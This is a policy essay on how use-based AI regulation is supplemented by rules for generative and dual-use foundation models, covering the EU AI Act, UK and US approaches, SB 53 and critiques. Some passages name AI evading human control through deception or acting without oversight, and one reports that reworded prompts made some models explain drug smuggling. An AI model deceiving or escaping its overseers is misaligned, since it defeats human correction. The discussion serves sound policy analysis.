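# Supplementary guidance for generative AI and dual-use foundation models within use-based AI regulation

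## Rules for uses and the models that do not fit them

Most governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) write rules for particular uses of it, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis. Some add a second layer, supplementary guidance for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, which addresses the general-purpose models behind many of these products through voluntary recommendations, binding duties or both. Supporters of this layer argue that some severe risks depend on how a developer builds a model, and that a regulator who looks at one use at a time will miss them. The European Union (EU) has put such a layer into law. The US federal government has relied mostly on executive orders and technical guidance, and the United Kingdom considered model-specific rules in 2023 and decided to wait.

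### Uses and outcomes

Use-based regulation sets duties according to what people use an AI system for, whichever model it contains. An outcome-based rule states the result to achieve or avoid and leaves the method to the regulated party. The first term describes when a rule applies and the second describes what it requires, though people often confuse them. A law that requires every employer who screens applicants with software to commission a yearly bias audit is use-based, but it prescribes a method. A law that forbids developers to release any model that gives substantial help to someone making a chemical weapon would be outcome-based, since developers could choose how to comply, but it would regulate the model rather than a particular use.

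Regulating AI by use and regulating it by outcome tend to go together because outcomes appear where somebody uses the tool. A regulator can see whether a lender treats applicants fairly, for example, only by looking at its lending. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a UK Government white paper, combines the two ideas by promising to regulate "based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications". In its examples, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be fairly low-risk even inside critical infrastructure, and a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same regulation as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

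### A credit scorer and a chat model

A tool that scores loan applicants has one purpose, to estimate how likely a person is to repay, and a financial regulator can judge how well it does that. The regulator can compare its predictions with later defaults, compare refusal rates between men and women, and order the lender to correct the tool or stop using it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses under EU law. Describing this as the work of one regulator is a simplification. The UK Government considered a hypothetical insurer that sets premiums with AI, and found that data protection, equality and consumer law could all apply to it, alongside financial services legislation. But all of those rules apply to the same decision about a customer, and the firm that makes the decision can be held responsible for it.

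A chat model is harder to classify. A recruiter may paste in forty CVs and ask for the best five candidates, a patient may describe chest pain and ask whether to worry, and a programmer may ask for the code of a payment page. The model is the same each time, but the stakes, the relevant law and the competent authority change. CV-sorting software is another entry on the European Commission's high-risk list, while a request to shorten a long article would not concern any regulator.

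Use-based rules can still cover much of this. The recruiter's employer is the deployer, the party that uses the resulting system, and equality law applies to the shortlist whichever software produced it. Defects in a model that many uses share are harder to address. As the UK Government observed, an improvement or a defect in a foundation model could quickly affect every product that others have adapted from it. An employment regulator who discovers such a defect can correct the hiring product, while clinics and software firms go on running the same model. Some abilities also fall outside every supervised use. Nobody seeks approval for a tool to plan cyberattacks, so no sectoral regulator examines a chat model for that ability.

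### Foundation models, generative AI and dual use

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, as Kutterer (2024) notes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the EU negotiations. EU law uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for much the same thing.

Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code. Most well-known foundation models are generative, but the two categories only partly overlap. A small program that clones one actor's voice is generative without being a foundation model, while some foundation models turn text into numbers for search engines and generate no recognisable content. This matters for guidance because the typical worries about generative AI concern its output (faked images, false statements, copied work) and arise with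 weak models as well as strong ones. Rules for particular systems can also address some of these worries. For example, the European Commission lists a ninth prohibited practice, due to take effect in December 2026, which covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous applications. A dual-use foundation model is accordingly a foundation model whose abilities could also seriously threaten security or public safety. The best-known definition comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under the order, an AI model had to meet five conditions:

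- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, a method in which a model learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its training data, without labels from human annotators.
- It contained at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It showed, or someone could easily modify it to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

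Three examples followed the last condition: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The words "such as" introduced them, so the list was not exhaustive.

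Many large language models satisfied the other four conditions, so the last one usually decided whether a model counted. A model met that condition if someone could easily modify it into a dangerous one, and the order added that technical safeguards against misuse did not take a model out of the category. A chatbot that refused every question about nerve agents was therefore still a dual-use foundation model if the underlying model contained the knowledge. The size condition narrowed the definition by excluding smaller models with the same dangerous skill. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in a report on downloadable models, but it cautioned that the AI community generally uses the shorter term without any minimum size, and that some foundation models have no dual-use abilities.

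President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The term survives in technical guidance, notably draft guidelines on misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. A similar idea returned to presidential policy in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a category of "covered frontier model". A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service interprets the new category as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, although the category is based only on cyber capabilities and the order left its definition to federal agencies.

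### Models and systems

These definitions all concern models, while most AI rules concern systems. The order, as published in the Federal Register, defines an AI model as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. It defines an AI system as any software, hardware, application, tool or other utility that operates wholly or partly using AI. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a model, to which its developer has added an interface, standing instructions, filters that block certain requests, and connections to other software such as a web search.

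One model can be part of thousands of systems run by unrelated companies. A system can be safer than its model because filters block harmful outputs, or more dangerous because someone has connected the model to a bank account or a laboratory robot. When a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, others can run the model without the original system's filters, which is why the 2023 order disregards safeguards in its definition. Because a system's filters and connections affect its safety, accurate tests of the model alone and of the finished product can give different results.

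### How the EU added a chapter on general-purpose models

*Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for EU legislators, describes the European Commission's original proposal for the Act, from April 2021, as focused on "the specific utilisation of AI systems and associated risks". The Commission sorted systems into four classes of risk: unacceptable, which would be banned; high, which would have to meet a set of requirements before sale; limited; and minimal. A system's class depended largely on its intended purpose, roughly the use that its provider specified in instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to Kutterer, the Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of applications to be high-risk.

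*Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, eucrim's report on the proposal, gives chatbots as the example of limited risk, which carries only minimum transparency duties, and spam filters as the example of minimal risk. In 2021 it was natural to think of a chatbot as one modest kind of product.

This scheme did not impose high-risk duties on the developer of a model without an intended purpose, because the developer had specified no high-risk use. The duties arose only when another company built the model into a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool, and they fell on that company. Under a recital, part of the explanatory text of an EU law, suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the firms that had duties. Kutterer explains that the Commission had mostly narrow models in mind, trained for one task such as classifying images, and assumed that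 a firm building a high-risk system could get the information it needed from its suppliers.

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, changed its approach with almost every new presidency. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The French presidency of early 2022 gave it its own title in the draft and extended some of the high-risk duties to it when it was used in a high-risk setting. The governments settled their position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, keeping that extension but leaving the details to later implementing rules. This text still regulated AI by its purpose, and Kutterer points to a large gap in it that would let developers escape the duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of use.

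OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January 2023 it had over 100 million users. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position on the AI Act, so it had time to react. In its position of 14 June 2023, it placed duties on foundation models whatever their eventual use. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design the models to prevent illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in the training data.

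Whether to regulate developers this far upstream became one of the most contested questions in the final talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, set out the positions as the talks stalled. The Parliament insisted on requirements for foundation models. The Commission and the Spanish presidency wanted two tiers of duties. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. Businesses also disagreed. The French developer Mistral AI complained of the compliance burden, while an alliance of small and medium-sized digital firms asked for requirements on foundation models. The centre proposed a compromise, with disclosure duties for all foundation models and stricter duties for those with demonstrated impact on society.

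On 8 December 2023, the negotiators reached a political agreement with two tiers of obligations for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to Kutterer, whose account relies partly on a leaked draft, every GPAI developer must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The second tier covers models with systemic risk, which is a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Their developers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 the following year, with general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

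Critics called this a departure from the Act's risk-based approach. Kutterer disagrees. She argues that systemic risks are by nature not confined to a single application, so covering them widens the approach without abandoning it. She is right that duties still rise with risk, but they no longer rise with purpose, which the original scheme used to measure risk. The general-purpose chapter is better understood as a second scheme beside the first, with its own measure of risk. The European Commission still introduces the Act as rules "regarding specific uses of AI", and the Act's four risk levels still apply to AI systems.

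### The UK's five principles

The UK Government responded differently to the same difficulty in a March 2023 white paper, which included a section called "Regulating the use – not the technology". The paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no statutory force. Ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them later, but only if monitoring showed a need. They rejected a new AI regulator because they thought it would bring complexity and confusion and would probably conflict with the work of existing regulators.

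The UK Government acknowledged that, under this arrangement, large language models were unlikely to be "directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", which made it hard to govern them and to manage risk along the supply chain. To cover risks that did not clearly fall to any regulator, it planned a central government function to monitor risks across the whole economy, including unlikely but very serious ones such as AI-assisted biological threats. It also raised the possibility of statutory reporting for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

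It still judged specific action on foundation models premature because such action could stifle innovation and slow adoption. It worried in particular about holding developers too responsible for what third parties later did with their models. The British plan of 2023 therefore identified a problem similar to the one that later moved the European Parliament, but proposed monitoring instead of duties. In its February 2024 consultation response, the UK Government kept the five principles and the sector-based approach. Regulation led by existing authorities remains the default there, according to *United Kingdom* by the law firm Ashurst.

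### The working parts of an added layer

A government that adds a layer of guidance for generative AI and dual-use foundation models must decide on its trigger, content, legal force and enforcement. The trigger is the test that determines which models are covered. The content is what developers should do, from publishing documents to testing for dangerous abilities. The legal force can range from advice to a binding duty. Enforcement requires someone to check compliance and a consequence for developers who do not comply.

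High-impact capability triggers the EU's version, and the law presumes a model has it above a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). The EU's version imposes the two tiers of binding duties, and a developer may show compliance by following a detailed, voluntary code of practice. An AI Office inside the Commission supervises compliance.

Executive Order 14409 covers models identified through a classified set of benchmarks for cyber capability. The government asks developers for 30 days to examine a covered model before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps in coverage if major developers don't participate. It adds that a narrow definition of covered models could leave gaps even if every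 developer took part.

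## Arguments for and against regulating models as well as uses

Before a government chooses a trigger or a legal form, it has to decide whether models need their own rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses a key debate in frontier AI policy, though it favors regulating the large companies that develop the models. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey by the think tank ICLE, finds that most AI bills in US state legislatures do not regulate how developers build AI systems.

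Regulating models as well as uses leaves the rules on uses in place. Supporters therefore only need to show that rules on models add some benefit, while critics can make their case by showing that such rules add a lot of cost and little safety.

### The case for acting upstream

Supporters rely on four claims, and it is possible to accept any of them without the rest.

One argument for regulating models is that abilities and defects that arise in training pass to every product built on the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, argued this in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), when France, Germany and Italy wanted to spare foundation models from binding rules. It wrote that biased training data will increase discriminatory outputs whatever product developers do. This is slightly overstated, because a developer can fine-tune a model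 (train it further on the developer's own examples), which can change its behaviour a great deal. The claim is more convincing for abilities than for behaviour. A company that builds a homework helper on a model with advanced hacking skills can add a filter to block their use, but it usually has no reliable way to remove the skills.

Another claim in favor of regulating models is that a regulator of a single use never sees the whole problem, whether it is a defect shared by many products or an ability, such as planning cyberattacks, that no supervised product uses. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes this as a problem of unknown unknowns, where a model might be dangerous but regulators have no meaningful access to it or knowledge of it. This is a good argument for reporting duties and a central body to collect the reports, but it does not by itself justify limits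 on what developers may build.

Supporters also point out that fixing a fault once in the model can replace many separate fixes in the products built on it. If a model tends to invent drug dosages and its developer does not fix the fault, every firm that uses the model in software for clinics must discover the problem and work around it, usually with less knowledge of the model than the developer has. The Future of Life Institute calls the foundation model a "single failure point" for this reason. The argument holds for faults that look the same in every product, but not for faults that depend on the setting, since a developer cannot check whether the nurses in a particular hospital read the warnings.

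The remaining claim is that rules on uses alone tend to take effect after harm has occurred. They can take effect earlier when a company declares what its product is for. EU law, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess it before sale. But someone planning an attack makes no such declaration, so the law normally reaches that person only once the police find out or the attack has happened. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) is otherwise sceptical of model-level rules but accepts this point for catastrophic harm. It draws a comparison with nuclear safety, where regulators restrict access to materials and prescribe safety protocols for plants because contamination is so severe and irreversible. This reasoning does not support early intervention against harms that a court can remedy with an order or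 a payment.

### When a weak rule downstream lowers safety

The four claims describe what model-level rules could add to rules on uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) goes further, arguing that rules on downstream firms alone can make products less safe than no rules at all. The argument rests on a game-theoretic model, a mathematical model in which each player chooses what is best for itself while anticipating the others' choices.

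The game has a regulator and two firms. The generalist creates a general-purpose model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular market. In the simplest version safety is a single number that starts at zero, and each firm can pay to raise it. Play proceeds in this order:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor, a minimum level, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue from the finished product.
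3. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety, or withdraws.
4. The specialist keeps that level or raises it, or withdraws.
5. The product earns revenue and the firms share it. If either firm has withdrawn, both get nothing.

Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, so buyers pay for safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the one before. Let *g* be the model's level of safety when the generalist hands it over and *s* the finished product's level. If the firms split the revenue equally and every cost and revenue parameter equals 1, the generalist earns *s*/2 − *g*² and the specialist earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)².

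Without a floor, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when it has added 0.25. The generalist foresees this, makes the same calculation about its own effort, and also contributes 0.25. The product ends up with a safety of 0.5, and each firm earns about 0.19.

Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone, below the 0.5 the firms already reach. The generalist can then contribute nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 0.4. The specialist complies because it still earns 0.04, which is better than withdrawing. The generalist earns 0.20, slightly more than before, and the safety of the product falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Without the floor, the generalist would have earned less by contributing nothing, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and the product would have earned less.

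The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to several combinations of floors, always with an equal split. The first and last rows match their own worked examples.

| Floor for generalist | Floor for specialist | Safety at handover | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
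| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When both firms face a safety floor, safety doubles and both earn more than without regulation. Laufer and colleagues explain that the floors act as a commitment device. Each firm would invest more in safety if it could trust the other to do the same, but without a law the specialist, who moves last, does better by cutting back. They suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

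The third row gives less support to a model-level layer. A strict floor for the specialist alone produces the same safety as the pair of floors, but it shifts the burden to the specialist, which is left with no profit and would withdraw if its costs rose at all. In this example, only floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety. Below that range the generalist still prefers to invest, and a floor of 0.5 or more cannot push safety below its old level. A government that accepted the argument could therefore make its downstream rules stricter, if it were willing to burden the smaller firms.

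The general theorem proves that, in every game of this simple kind where both firms receive some of the revenue, some weak floor for the specialist alone will lower safety. It does not establish by how much. The loss can be tiny. When Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over their shares, a floor of 0.49 reduced safety from 0.50 to 0.49. They also simulated 49,686 games in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that regulation backfired when the floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

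These conclusions depend on assumptions that real markets may not satisfy. The theorem requires costs to rise with the square of effort, although Laufer and colleagues expect the proof to extend to steeper curves. It also assumes that both firms foresee each other's moves, that everyone complies with the safety floor, and that a regulator can measure safety. It includes no rival generalists that a dissatisfied specialist could switch to, and the paper contains no data on actual companies. Perhaps the most important assumption is that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist neglects. That is plausible for a medical chatbot that needs better answers, but much less so for a model with a dangerous ability. When somebody misuses a chat model directly, there may be no specialist involved. The result is therefore better evidence about the safety of ordinary products than about dual-use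 risks.

### Shallow properties

Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because they have so many different uses. They contrast these models with older, task-specific tools, such as those that screen tenants or job applicants. Whatever the sector, these tools help somebody make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and one set of rules can address them all. The uses of a general-purpose model do not share concerns in this way. A children's story raises questions about suitable content, while a legal brief raises questions about invented citations and client confidentiality. A rule that covers both has to leave out the details that made each use a concern.

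They argue that the properties common to all uses of a model tend to be technical, such as its size or the computing power that went into it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor proxies for harm. The resulting rules are broad in scope and "shallow in substance", and may also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method the rule didn't cover. This produced commercially useful traits, with risks that may be comparable or greater.

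The objection is persuasive against a rule that tries to prevent every harm at the level of the model, but weaker against model-level rules with a narrow purpose. A regulator can use a technical property to choose which models to examine without prejudging what it will find, much as a tax authority may audit all firms above a certain turnover without treating that turnover as an offence. The duties on covered models can then concern substantive risks, such as whether a model helps people make weapons. Uses also have more in common than Wang and colleagues suggest when the concern is a dangerous ability or theft of the model, because neither depends on whether the customer writes stories or briefs.

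Some proponents of regulating uses accept technical rules on models as a last resort, under three conditions: rules on uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh the harm it may do. They discuss engineered pandemics as a possible case. Their disagreement with supporters of model regulation is therefore about how many risks meet these conditions, which is mostly a question of fact. The third condition also requires a value judgement about how much useful research a society should give up to reduce a small chance of disaster.

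### Safety and the setting of use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model cannot be safe or unsafe on its own. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to harmful content. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To ensure that the model never helped with phishing, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

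The same problem arises in other cases. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so the only way to ensure that a model never helps one is to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be placed where attacks happen. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

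Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, similarly compares models with ordinary tools, arguing that a model's creator can no more prevent harmful use than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can (quoted in Willison, 2024). The Future of Life Institute replies that restrictions on how people develop and distribute a technology can reduce its destructive capacity whatever its users intend. The reply is right where design makes a difference. Any hammer that can drive nails can also injure someone, but an AI developer can sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data, and can always decide who gets access to the finished model.

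The phishing example shows that a model often lacks the information to tell a good request from a bad one, but not that all models are equally dangerous. Whether a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a bank's software depends on the model and the tools around it, and a model without that skill doesn't pose this risk, whoever uses it. Training strongly affects whether a model has such an ability, even though context determines whether someone uses it for harm. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen replies more generally that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

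Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to this than their title suggests. They write mainly about misuse, and say that their argument applies less strongly to bias or accidents. They make exceptions for content that is wrong in any setting, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also want to keep red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what it can be made to do, as a way to give defenders early warning of new abilities. They think outsiders should lead it, because a developer that discovers its model is good at hacking may have no way to prevent the misuse and would rather not know. Supporters of a model-level layer also ask for early warning from independent tests of models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose treating a good result as proof that nobody can misuse the model.

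Researchers can test part of this dispute by comparing how much damage email scanners and model refusals each prevent, and how many legitimate requests each blocks. The results probably differ by type of misuse, and results from 2024 may not hold for later models.

### What a test can prove

Model-level rules that rely on tests are only as good as the tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that current tests are not good enough to support such rules, and compares them with crash tests for cars. Engineers can infer that a car that withstands a collision at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed, because they understand the physical causes of the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of large language models. A model that refuses one dangerous request may accept the next, and no one can predict which features of a request will determine whether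 the model refuses.

To show this, they took 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a collection based on government rules and company policies, and wrote each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capital letters or the wording of the introduction. They gave all of them to 11 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and had another model judge whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20 per cent. Some models explained how to smuggle drugs when given one version of the request but refused when given another.

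These results are good evidence that a single score for refusals is unreliable. They are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, which the experiment did not include, and an automated judge may have added some variation. The experiment also measured whether models refuse, while a regulator may care more about what they can do. If a model completes a cyberattack in the laboratory even once, the regulator knows that it has the ability, but if it fails a hundred times, the regulator cannot be sure that the ability is absent. A test can therefore justify extra duties for a model more easily than it can justify declaring the model safe. The objection applies to a layer of regulation that certifies models as safe, but not to one that uses tests to find problems.

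Stanovsky and colleagues would classify applications instead. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, would need ongoing involvement from a human expert and audits of real outputs, and low-risk ones would need warnings to users. The proposal sensibly avoids relying on benchmark scores, but it offers little protection against someone who misuses a model outside any declared application. Human experts can also fail, so the proposal calls for research on how to keep them from approving everything automatically.

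Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, extends the criticism to AI agents, which use software tools and act in several steps. A regulator who certifies an agent today cannot predict what it will do with a tool that does not exist yet. Stoica, a computer scientist who co-founded several AI companies, would rather watch how systems behave after release and hold people responsible for demonstrable harm, as the law does with human conduct. His comparison with prison is exaggerated, because a duty to test a model is closer to a driving test than to a prison sentence. He accepts testing before release as a baseline and mentions the qualifications that society demands of drivers and doctors, but he opposes relying on the test alone. His alternative also requires that somebody can still correct the harm after observing it, which may not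 be possible in the rare disasters for which supporters want to regulate models as well as uses.

Better research could narrow the disagreement about how well test results predict behaviour in the world, but research alone cannot settle how much uncertainty a government should tolerate before it acts. For example, two people may agree that a test misses a fifth of dangerous cases and still disagree about whether the government should require it.

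### Free speech and published models

An essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in early 2026 raised two further objections, one based on US speech law and the other on the failure of controls on publication. Both have a precedent in the 1990s dispute over encryption, when the US government required licences to export strong encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to obtain official permission before speaking. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

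If the parameters of a model resemble source code, a law that required a licence to publish them could also be struck down. The comparison is questionable, because programmers write and read source code to learn from one another, while nobody reads billions of numbers to find out what a developer thinks. Even code that is protected as speech can be regulated. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

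The objection is strongest against a ban on publication. It is weaker against a duty to test a model or protect it from theft, which restricts nobody's speech in any obvious way. A duty to publish a safety report raises the separate question of how far the government may compel a company to speak. US courts would decide which of these rules survive, and their decisions would not bind the European Union or South Korea.

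The practical objection to regulating models is that controls on publication do not work. Strong encryption spread worldwide despite export rules, partly because activists printed the code in books, which the rules did not cover. Published models are at least as easy to copy, and a developer in another country may publish a similar one. But because nobody can recall a published model, there is also reason to examine it before release. Much model-level regulation also does not depend on stopping publication, since it can apply to companies that keep their parameters private. Whether delaying publication by some months helps depends on how fast other developers catch up and what defenders do with the time.

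### Who may build the models

Some opponents would resist regulation of models even if it reduced misuse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, warns that regulating model development could create an imbalance of power that destroys society, and that the effects might be irreversible. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a more commercial version of the argument, that heavy requirements favour large companies over small ones and leave consumers with fewer choices. It adds that earlier laws regulated browsers and websites but not the underlying internet protocols. The firm invests in the small companies it wants to protect, so its claims about costs should be checked, though not dismissed for that reason.

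Supporters of the layer also cite the interests of small firms. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that exempting foundation models would shift the burden onto application developers, and cited an alliance that spoke for 45,000 enterprises. The institute is concerned about companies that build products on other developers' models, whereas Andreessen Horowitz is concerned about start-ups that want to train their own. A threshold that exempts smaller developers would partly address Andreessen Horowitz's concern, but it would not help a start-up that hopes to outgrow the exemption.

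Economists can study the cost of compliance and its effect on competition. The deeper disagreement is over which danger is worse. Someone who fears that a few companies or governments will have exclusive control of powerful AI may accept more misuse in exchange for wide access, while someone who fears an engineered pandemic may accept more concentrated control. Better evidence about either danger would inform that choice, but people would still have to judge how much of one danger to accept to avoid the other.

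## Which risks count as severe or novel

Many critics of model-level rules would accept them for a few extreme risks, so it matters how a law defines those risks. California and the EU both start from severity, though they measure it differently, and guidance on generative AI also considers whether a risk is new. To justify regulating a model, a regulator also needs to know how much the model adds to what people could already do, and whether its developer can reduce the risk better than anyone further down the supply chain.

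### California's numbers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". In the text held by AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and loss exceed $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

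- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The figures are a political choice. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A fixed number gives developers some certainty about what they must assess, even though there is no important difference between 50 victims and 51.

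The other conditions probably exclude more than the numerical thresholds do. If a model helped criminals defraud 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the definition would not normally cover the $2 billion in losses, because they arise from many separate incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of the Californian and EU incident rules that found this gap, with no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Under the human oversight condition, an attack that shuts down a hospital network can count if an AI agent acts on its own, but may not if a skilled hacker directs the same model at every step, even though the harm to patients is no smaller. The law has no such condition for weapons, where it expects a human to be involved.

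### The EU's systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reprints, defines systemic risk without figures, as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, or to society more broadly, and it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced GPAI models.

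This covers harms that SB 53 leaves out, such as damage to fundamental rights, but it gives a developer much less certainty. It is also relative, so as the frontier advances, an ability can stop being "high-impact" while remaining just as dangerous. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to say that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This is partly reasonable, because restricting one new model does little about an ability that dozens of older models already have. But if the ability has spread faster than society's defences against it, the risk is larger than when the law covered it.

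The Code makes the definition more concrete by naming four risks that its signatories, the developers who have agreed to follow it, must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise when a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
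- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they must consider include discrimination, false content, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Before treating any of these as systemic, a signatory must assess whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The Code adds considerations such as how fast the harm would occur and whether it could be reversed. Sexual imagery is probably not specific to high-impact capabilities, because weak image models produce it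 too.

### New risks and old risks made worse

Some risks hardly existed before generative AI. A generative model can invent a court judgment and attach a plausible citation, whereas a search engine can only lead a lawyer to a false web page that already exists. Other risks are old, and generative AI makes them worse by reducing the cost, skill or time required. For example, people used Photoshop to make sexual images of others long before image generators existed. NIST's list of twelve generative AI risks includes both kinds.

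Whether a risk is new is a poor guide to its importance. Invented citations are a new problem, but they usually do little harm compared with a biological attack, an old danger that could kill many people. Novelty matters to a regulator mainly because a new risk is more likely to fall outside existing law. Some law normally covers the old risks that generative AI worsens, but the regulator has to find out whether that law still works.

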